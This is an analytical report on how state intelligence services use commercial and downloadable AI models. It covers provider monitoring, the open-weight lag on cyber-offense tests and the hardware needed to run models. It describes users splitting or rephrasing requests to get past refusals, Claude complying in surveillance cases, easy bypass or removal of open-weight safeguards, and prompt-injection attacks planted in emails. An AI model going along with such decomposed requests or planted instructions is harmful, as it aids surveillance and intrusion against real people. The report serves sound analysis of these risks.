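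Palo Alto Networks concludes that the American companies' controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. That is plausible, at least for OpenAI's controls, but a hacker in China might have preferred DeepSeek anyway, because it was available there without a proxy.

The hacker still relied on a commercial provider, because the requests to DeepSeek went to the company's own servers. Unit 42 found the operation only because the agent, when asked to start a file server, exposed the hacker's entire home folder to the internet.

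### How far to trust the companies' evidence

Companies can publish only the cases they catch, and Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Nobody outside the company knows how many state users it missed, so the reports cannot show what share of state users monitoring catches.

The cases probably also over-represent careless users. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but their staff repeatedly told Claude where they worked. One user in China revealed that they were an information security officer for the state. An intelligence service that kept such details out of its prompts would be harder to identify. The provider might ban its accounts along with millions of ordinary ones without linking them to a state, or might never notice them.

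Attribution is also becoming harder. Anthropic acknowledges that, with AI doing much of the work, sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The company investigated a group in the Chinese city of Changsha that searched for unknown flaws in security products, scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, and Anthropic did not attribute the group to the state.

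Other organisations support some of the findings. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the technique the Russian group used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence abroad, led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. But for most of the Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic's own account is the only evidence.

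AI companies also have mixed motives. They benefit if their monitoring looks effective, and stories about spies who depend on their models are a kind of advertising. But Anthropic also reports some embarrassing failures. In one of the Chinese police and state security cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. The company gains little from such admissions, so they are easier to believe than its general claim to have "disrupted" every operation. In the weapons cases, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to the user, which would fall far short of stopping an operation by a service like Mali's.

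### Why use a monitored model at all

Many state users have turned up on Claude and Gemini, which is surprising because a downloaded model would keep their requests private. According to Anthropic, some did not know they were using Claude, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded their requests to it. These users included one, probably affiliated with the PLA, who was analysing camera footage of one person's movements, and an IT operator handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry.

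The users who deliberately chose an American model may have done so because it was better, and the Malian and PLA-linked cases are the best evidence for this. In Mali, Claude did the difficult engineering and local models then did the routine work. The PLA-linked researcher also ran a local model but relied on Claude for programming. For work that a service does once, such as designing a system, a few months with the best available model may be worth the risk of exposure.

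Convenience seems a more likely reason than quality for using Claude to produce the daily press briefings. Summarising 30 news articles does not require one of the best models, and Chinese models handle Chinese well. A provider's customers don't need their own accelerators or staff to maintain them, and they get ready-made tools for running code and producing documents. Many of the users that Anthropic caught were contractors, consultants or local offices, which may not have had suitable machines. The Russian group and the attackers behind GTG-1002 are the clearest examples of well-resourced services, and both used Claude for intrusions, where a better model matters more.

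Deniability is a weaker explanation for choosing an American model, because a model run on the service's own machines leaves no record with a provider. A service that has already decided to use an American model can hide its role with an account in a false name or a stolen API key, which points to the key's owner.

Getting caught seems to have few consequences for state operators. An officer in Moscow or Beijing has little reason to fear arrest over a closed Claude account, and can often get another. But getting caught does expose information about their operations. Anthropic published the names of the Russian group's malware and described its methods, which gives defenders something to look for. It also learned which activists a Chinese state security bureau was watching and which details of overseas protests the bureau wanted. An agency headquarters that guards its secrets closely should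 mind this exposure much more than a contractor paid by the report.

Intelligence services therefore most likely use American models because they are better for difficult work and more convenient for the rest, and because getting caught has few consequences. If so, American models should become less attractive as downloadable ones improve and become easier to run, and services that have been embarrassed by exposure may switch sooner.

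### Which of the four powers the record supports

Refusals have had mixed results. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent once the developer divided the work into smaller pieces. Claude also refused to help the Russian operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, and to assist with covert interrogation in the Syrian case. In one of the Chinese police cases, it refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Refusals seem to block the crudest requests but to do much less against a patient user whose individual requests look harmless.

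Of the powers providers have, cutting users off has the weakest evidence behind it. A ban can interrupt work that still needs the provider's model, but users return, and software they have already built with it keeps running. Neither the GTG-1002 report nor the Malian and Russian cases show that a ban ended an intelligence service's activity.

Informing others looks more promising, though its effect is hard to measure. Anthropic warned organisations affected by GTG-1002 during its investigation, so they could change their passwords and search their networks for intruders. The company does not say whether any warning arrived in time to prevent a theft.

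Of a provider's powers, the power to see what users are doing has the most evidence behind it. By reading what its users typed, Anthropic learned about a covert recruitment effort in Syria, a staff manual inside a Chinese security bureau and a national wiretapping system in Mali, all of which a government would normally need spies to discover. The power to inform others depends on the power to see, because a provider can only warn people about what it has seen.

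## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

By late 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, depending on the test and how testers measured the gap. Closed models improved so quickly during the year that a few months could separate a model that stalled partway through an attack from one that finished it.

### How to measure a lag

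In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures a model's lag at release as the number of days between the publication of its weights and the earlier public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

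The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, so an intelligence service still running it in early November was more than six months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was already 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

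Scores on different tests do not share a scale, so testers often combine them statistically. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, adapts a method from human examinations. It gives every model an ability, θ (theta), and every task a difficulty, δ (delta), and picks the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. The estimated chance that a model completes a task is:

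1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On the scale used in CAISI's charts, a model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of success, which is a 91 per cent chance. A downloadable model's lag is the time since a closed model first had the same ability.

By this method, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which put it six months behind. In cyber work it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a model that does well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

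### Short exercises and long attacks

In July 2026 AISI estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It based the estimate on two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen exercises suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

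At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI's longer test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models for cyber work.

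AISI gives the range less weight than the short exercises because it has far fewer ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to an intelligence service because a human operator can get a model past one hard step, but a model that keeps losing track of its plan needs constant supervision and saves the service little labour.

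The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On exercises that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per exercise and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These prices are for hosted access. An intelligence service running a model on its own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead. At the advertised prices, the budget for one attempt with Opus would cover about 70 with V4-Pro, though each would probably get less far.

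### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The closed models in that comparison dated from February or earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Kimi K3, a downloadable model, trailed the best closed models in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

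The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Triggering a crash earns the fewest points, and running any code the attacker likes earns the most. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models managed to run their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not manage it on any.

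Small differences on this test mean little. Earlier in July, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark. But the gap between 32 and 76 per cent is much too large to be explained by variation between measurements.

The security-testing company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, as an intelligence service would. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, says Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 completed none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve looking for unknown flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the model had enough security knowledge but was less reliable than the best closed models over long operations.

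Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap on ExploitBench. It scored 54.4 per cent at its launch in August, more than double its predecessor's result, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, because both can build complete attacks on software flaws unaided. They work for Anthropic, which gains if a free competitor looks dangerous. But Z.ai itself advertised much the same ability, and claimed that GLM-5.3 had narrowly beaten the newer Mythos 5 on another cyber benchmark.

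Jaeho Lee's experiment in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) is closer to what an intelligence service might do. Lee gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Such fixes reveal where the flaws are, so an attacker does not have to discover them. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed one click from the victim.

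### A downloadable match for Mythos 5

In December AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

These networks were better protected than The Last Ones. On one, called Doing Life, every machine ran antivirus software and the testers had turned off weaker login methods, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Both models used the same agent software and hacking tools, without internet access.

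*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

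Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, so the expense would hardly deter a state from trying again. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who would then change passwords and watch for the next one.

Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest of the ranges. Martin notes that two newer closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had both completed it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had therefore caught up with June's best closed model while OpenAI had moved further ahead. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, although the downloadable models had become much more capable.

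### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, as measured by its general index of model ability. Its separate October estimate for cyber ability is six to seven months, which is Barry's figure for GLM-5.3. The table compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
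|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General | Average of the best models | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber, several benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short exercises | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, several benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
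| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 to 5, from the release months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring the lag from different dates. Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the best open-weight model as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". This suggests that Epoch counted back from October, which gives March or April; Mythos Preview came out in April. Counting from GLM-5.3's launch in August instead gives a lag of four or five months, in line with AISI's figures.

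Developers can also release a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November. An intelligence agency that wanted to keep its requests private had to wait until November to use the model.

The estimates also use different closed models for comparison. Raschka considers only publicly released models, whereas AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected customers. His shorter lag therefore measures how far downloadable models trail the closed models available to the public, and they are further behind what Anthropic's selected customers can use.

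Downloadable models may also trail by different amounts in general and cyber ability. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 learned partly by distillation from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have seen few good examples of that work. This explanation fits Kimi K3's results but not GLM-5.2's, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cyber.

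The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. In a report on Chinese models, they write that China's models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cyber security, citing Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with a model announced five months earlier. That comparison is a good reason to doubt that six months was ever safe, but it is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk, because five months is within the range AISI had already reported in July.

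### How the tests could mislead

None of AISI's ranges has people defending it. The Last Ones also doesn't penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. These conditions inflate the results of both open and closed models, and may inflate those of open models more. If open models make more mistakes over a long operation, as Irregular found with Kimi K3, an alert defender would have more chances to notice them.

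The token limit, by contrast, may understate what a service could do with its own machines. It could let a model continue well past 100 million tokens, and some attacks that stalled might then succeed. The limit does not seem to have affected the comparison on the short exercises. AISI repeated them with a larger set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

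AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An intelligence service could do considerably more, such as training a downloaded model further on records of its own past operations. No public tester has those records, and the service would never send them to Anthropic.

Developers' claims tend to overstate how well open models perform. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train on the answers. An index built from public benchmarks could also overstate ability, because the model's developer may have trained on the answers.

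For a hostile service, the most important limitation of these tests is that UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' filters to measure the most the models could do. The versions on public sale have the filters on, so a Russian officer with a false-name account would have to disguise the work or break it into harmless-looking pieces. The practical difference between that account and a downloaded Kimi is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and for some attacks Kimi may already be the better tool. An American agency whose contract relaxes the filters would get something closer to the tested version.

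The comparisons also leave out models that developers have finished but not released. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the true lag behind Anthropic or OpenAI is longer than any of these figures, but the extra lag affects a foreign service only if somebody uses the unreleased model against it or to protect its targets.

### Safeguards in published weights

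A hostile service that downloads a model may lose some capability, but it loses almost nothing to the model's safeguards. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its July tests, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused an exercise and the testers easily got past the refusals. In December, an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended more on how a request was worded than on what it asked for. The model refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks on software as an agent without stating such a purpose. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude with its filters on.

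These results describe models as their developers released them. An intelligence service that has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee's report puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars, which is trivial for a state.

### Translation, long documents and other intelligence work

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Most intelligence work is reading, and there the gap may be smaller.

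CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, is nearly as good as the best closed models at answering self-contained questions but much worse at long jobs with many dependent steps. On graduate-level science questions it scored 91 per cent, while Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored between 91 and 96. On CAISI's private software test, which involves rewriting a whole program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and the closed models between 61 and 80. Summarising an intercepted e-mail or deciding whether a post mentions troop movements is more like answering a self-contained question.

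The closest comparison for languages is CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. It scored 83 per cent on general-knowledge questions in several languages, compared with 88 for GPT-5 and 84 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss scored 78, below all the Chinese models tested. An American agency that avoids Chinese models for security reasons might therefore lose more foreign-language performance than a Russian agency willing to use them.

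This test is a limited guide to translation. A model can answer a history question in a language and still misread slang in a tapped phone call. An average over several languages can also hide a poor result in the one the service needs. A service could check translation quality with little effort by having its own linguists mark the model's translations of old intercepts.

Chinese open-weight models can also censor their answers, a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An analyst in Taipei who asks such a model about the Communist Party's leaders may therefore get a more evasive or slanted answer in Chinese than in English. This could also be a problem for China's own intelligence services, which need accurate reports on subjects the Party prefers to avoid.

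Downloadable models can also take in very long documents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model's limit as one million tokens at a time, or well over a thousand pages. That is enough for a long case file but not for the hundreds of gigabytes that the Russian group had Claude organise, so other software would have to select what the model reads. The limit also does not show how reliably the model finds one sentence among a thousand pages, or how often it invents one. Closed models invent things too, as when Claude gave the GTG-1002 attackers passwords that did not work.

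Spies also read material written by people who want to deceive them. If an AI agent sorts a target's mailbox, the target can plant an e-mail containing instructions for the agent, such as to forward its files elsewhere. CAISI tested models against instructions planted in e-mails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software that kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A foreign service that learned which model its opponent used could download the same weights and practise attacks on them indefinitely.

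### Planning in years

An intelligence service that builds a translation or search system to last five years will probably run several generations of models on it, so it makes little difference whether the first is four or seven months behind the best closed models. The service can buy machines, train staff and write software around today's Kimi, then replace the weights when something better appears. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the current level of the best closed ones in 2027, according to Martin. A service that starts preparing now might barely have its system working by then.

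The lag matters more for an operation with a deadline. A service that wants to read a ministry's e-mail before a summit in six weeks can't wait for next year's model, but it may not need one. Lee's Firefox attacks relied on the delay between a public fix and its arrival on people's computers, and a downloadable model could already exploit that delay.

Intelligence services keep some unreported software flaws secret for years so that they can use them when needed, but a defender with a better model may find them first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became available to attackers. Any that a hostile service was saving could become useless once the repair was installed. A lead of a few months can therefore hurt even a service that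 is willing to wait for comparable models.

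## How much hardware a service needs

An intelligence service can run the best downloadable models on a few servers, each costing a few hundred thousand dollars. A server here means one machine with eight accelerators, linked closely enough to run the same model together. The number of servers depends on the size of the model, the amount of text to be processed and how quickly the service needs answers.

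### Fitting the weights into memory

Accelerators are fast only when the numbers they need are in their own memory, so a server should have room for all of a model's weights. The space required is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Kimi K3 is a good example because several outsiders have published measurements of it. It has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits, so the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has about 1.13 terabytes, so the model needs two servers, which hold it with memory to spare.

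The published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators. That is 160 gigabytes more than the formula gives, because some of the weights have 16 bits, as a user on Hugging Face explains. The difference doesn't matter for two H200 servers, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has only 1.54 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3 fits on that server by the formula but does not load in practice, so the actual file size is a better guide for buyers.

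Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, four times what the formula gives. Other guides list fewer. *Kimi K3*, the guide for SGLang, a free program that runs downloaded models, lists 16 H200s, 16 B200s, eight of the larger B300s or 32 of Huawei's Ascend cards. For heavy use it doubles the H200s to 32, and NVIDIA's instructions also list 32. Sixteen H200s are enough to load the model and serve a few people, while the higher numbers are for many users at once.

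A user on Hugging Face got the smaller set-up working in July 2026. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each of the 16 H200s, and the model took 13 minutes to start.

The other models discussed so far need less memory. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, according to the cloud company Lambda, and GLM-5.2 is the same size. DeepSeek V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The table also shows how many weights each model uses for each token, which affects its speed.

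| Model | Weights | Used per token | Bits per weight | Memory by the formula | Smallest H200 set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4 | 1,400 GB | Two servers |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4 | 800 GB | One server |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 8 | 744 GB | One server |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | About 5 billion | 4 | 60 GB | One chip |

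The last of these also fits on an under-desk workstation with a single large graphics card, such as Nvidia's 96-gigabyte RTX Pro 6000.

Hardware that suits one model may be too small for the next. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of V4-Pro, take up about 156 gigabytes, which two such cards can hold. Its successor needs about 510 gigabytes, according to *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A service that plans to replace its weights every year should buy more memory than today's model requires.

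### Room for the text

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every token it has read, it keeps intermediate results so that it does not have to calculate them again for each new word. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Its size is roughly:

cache memory = tokens in all open sessions × bytes per token

In the Hugging Face user's test, a cache of 7.95 gigabytes on each chip held 308,608 tokens, or about 26 kilobytes per token. All users of the two servers share that capacity. It is plenty for short questions, but agents' requests include long histories. In the recorded sessions that Quilici and colleagues use to test V4-Pro, the median request has 88,000 tokens of input. The two servers could hold about three sessions of that length at once.

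This is the main reason the recommended set-ups are so much larger than the minimum. A B200 server running V4-Pro has room for about 22 million tokens. A B300 server has only 50% more memory but has room for about 43 million, because the weights take up the same space on both and all the extra memory is available for text.

### What limits the speed

To produce a token, the chips have to read the weights involved from memory. For a single user this usually takes longer than the calculation itself, so the speed cannot exceed:

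tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read each second. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so sixteen read about 77. If Kimi K3 used all of its 1.4 terabytes of weights for every token, it could produce at most 55 tokens a second for one user.

Kimi K3 avoids this by dividing most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and sending each token to only 16 of them. It therefore reads about 52 gigabytes per token, which raises the limit to nearly 1,500 tokens a second. All the weights must still be in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

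The Hugging Face user measured 16.8 tokens a second, far below either limit. The H200 has to convert Kimi K3's four-bit numbers before calculating with them, and the two servers constantly exchange partial results over a network. The formula is useful for comparing models, but a buyer needs measurements of actual speed.

Serving many people at once makes much better use of the same chips. Zheng and colleagues approximate the time a chip spends on the experts in one layer of the model as the larger of two terms:

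time ≈ max(2pL / C, pUs / M)

Here p is the number of weights in one expert, and s is the number of bytes per weight. L is the number of times a token goes to an expert, and U is the number of different experts in use. C is the number of calculations the chip can do per second, and M is its memory bandwidth. The first term is the time spent calculating, and the second is the time spent reading from memory.

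With one user, the chip reads an expert from memory for a single token, but with a hundred users, several tokens go to the same expert and the chip reads it once for all of them. L keeps rising with the number of requests, but U stops rising when every expert is in use. Additional tokens then take almost no extra time until the calculations become the bottleneck.

Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured the effect for gpt-oss-120b on one H200. A single request received 190 tokens a second. When the chip handled 128 requests at once, each received 21, which is still faster than most people read, and total output rose 14-fold to 2,668 tokens a second. This gain eventually stops. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*, an H200 server gained nothing when the number of requests doubled from 32 to 64.

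A large service with one shared machine therefore gets more from each chip than a small team whose machine sits idle between questions.

### Why re-read input costs so little

An agent sends the model its whole history at every step. During an intrusion, that history might be a map of the network, the commands so far and their output, with one new line at the end. If the intermediate results for the old part are still cached, the model only has to process the new line.

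Umans, a small company that hosts open-weight models, measured how long Kimi K3 took to start answering. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports 150.7 seconds for a prompt of just over a million tokens and 1.96 seconds for a follow-up question in the same session.

New input costs more than re-read input but less than output. The chips can process thousands of input tokens in one pass because the whole text is available from the start, but they have to produce output one token at a time. Umans charges $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million re-read input tokens.

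In Quilici and colleagues' coding sessions, more than 95 per cent of the input is text the server has already processed and can reuse from its cache, and the median V4-Pro request produces only 413 tokens of output. A hundred million tokens of agent work therefore takes much less computation than a hundred million tokens of translation. This advantage disappears if the cache is too small, because the server then has to discard old results and recalculate them.

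### Three workloads

The estimates below cover an intrusion team, a headquarters full of analysts and a stream of intercepted messages. Each starts by dividing the daily number of tokens by the seconds available for the work.

Suppose an intrusion team makes 20 runs a day, each using the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on its cyber range. That is two billion tokens a day, or an average of about 23,000 a second. Assume that the count includes re-read input and that the agents behave like the coding agents in SemiAnalysis's benchmark.

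Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports that on that benchmark, a B300 chip running Kimi K3 handles 4,051 tokens a second when each agent receives 100 tokens a second. The team needs six chips to reach the required speed and eight to hold the model's weights, so one server is enough. If no input could be reused, the team would need about five servers. That estimate comes from tests by Umans, which cleared the cache before every round and got 552 tokens of output a second from a B300 server, or about 5,100 tokens a second including input.

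Older chips do far worse with Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports only 70 tokens a second per H200, so the same work would take 331 chips, or 42 servers. That figure probably understates the H200's speed, because it comes from a test with about one session at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the poor performance mostly to software, which nobody has tuned for running this model on that generation of chips.

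A team with only H200s would do better to choose a model other than Kimi K3. According to NVIDIA, its newer GB300 system does up to 80 times as much work per megawatt as the H200 when running Kimi K3, but only up to 15 times as much when running V4-Pro.

Now suppose that 2,000 analysts each use 500,000 tokens a day, enough for about 54 requests, each with several pages of input and a page or two of output. Together they use a billion tokens a day. If they all work the same eight hours, the servers have to handle about 35,000 tokens a second, although only 100 to 200 requests are in progress at any moment.

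SemiAnalysis measured GLM-5 with requests of this length. An H200 chip running the eight-bit version handled 852 tokens a second, so the service would need six servers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B300*, a B300 chip running a four-bit version handled 2,988 tokens a second, so two servers would be enough. If demand doubled at busy times, the service would need 11 H200 servers or three B300 servers.

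The third workload is ten million intercepted messages a day, at 400 tokens each for input and output together. That makes four billion tokens a day, or about 46,000 a second around the clock. A small model such as gpt-oss-120b may be good enough, at least for languages it handles well.

The number of chips depends on what the service wants done with the messages. If the model only sorts them and replies with a few words, nearly all the tokens are input. Signal65's H200 handled 21,032 tokens a second on a similar mix, so three chips would be enough. If the model translates every message, about half the tokens are output. The service would then need nine chips, at 2,668 output tokens a second per chip, and so a second server.

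A better model would need more hardware. Translating all ten million messages with a model the size of GLM-5.2 might take as many as nine B300 servers. That estimate is scaled up from SemiAnalysis's figures for longer requests, and short messages would probably run faster.

### Price and power

Reliable purchase prices are scarce. A Hugging Face user estimates that 35 H100s, the generation before the H200, cost $875,000 to $1.4 million, or $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of ownership for the largest cloud companies at $1.22 an hour for an H200 and $2.26 for a B300. Over four years, that is about $340,000 per H200 server and $630,000 per B300 server, including electricity.

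An intelligence service buys in smaller numbers and probably pays more. The table uses assumed prices of $350,000 for an H200 server and $600,000 for a B300 server, excluding electricity. Its power figures, 1.4 kilowatts per H200 and 2.1 per B300, are derived from SemiAnalysis's figures for throughput per megawatt, with the closely related GB300 standing in for the B300. Signal65 measured 680 watts for an H200 alone, so the 1.4-kilowatt figure evidently includes a share of the power used by surrounding equipment.

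| Workload | Model | Tokens per second | Servers | Purchase price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 intrusion runs a day | Kimi K3 | 23,000 | 1 with B300s | $0.6 million | 17 kW |
| The same, on older chips | Kimi K3 | 23,000 | 42 with H200s | $14.7 million | 460 kW |
| 2,000 analysts | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 35,000 | 2 with B300s | $1.2 million | 34 kW |
| The same, on older chips | GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 35,000 | 6 with H200s | $2.1 million | 66 kW |
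| 10 million messages, sorted | gpt-oss-120b | 46,000 | 1 with H200s | $0.35 million | 11 kW |
| 10 million messages, translated | gpt-oss-120b | 46,000 | 2 with H200s | $0.7 million | 22 kW |

The service would spend about $2.5 million on five servers if it used B300s for the first two jobs and H200s for translating the messages. The servers would draw about 73 kilowatts, less than many motorway chargers for electric cars deliver. They would fit in an ordinary machine room, and outsiders would not notice them from the electricity bill.

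These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the benchmarks are run by specialists who tune the software and keep the chips busy all the time. Even double the cost would be small for a national intelligence service, provided that it can buy the chips at all.

### What companies that host models report

Umans, a company with no outside investors, says it processes a trillion tokens a week across all its models, or about 143 billion a day. That is 20 times the three workloads combined. Umans put Kimi K3 online the day Moonshot published the weights, without an agreement with Moonshot or advance notice of the model.

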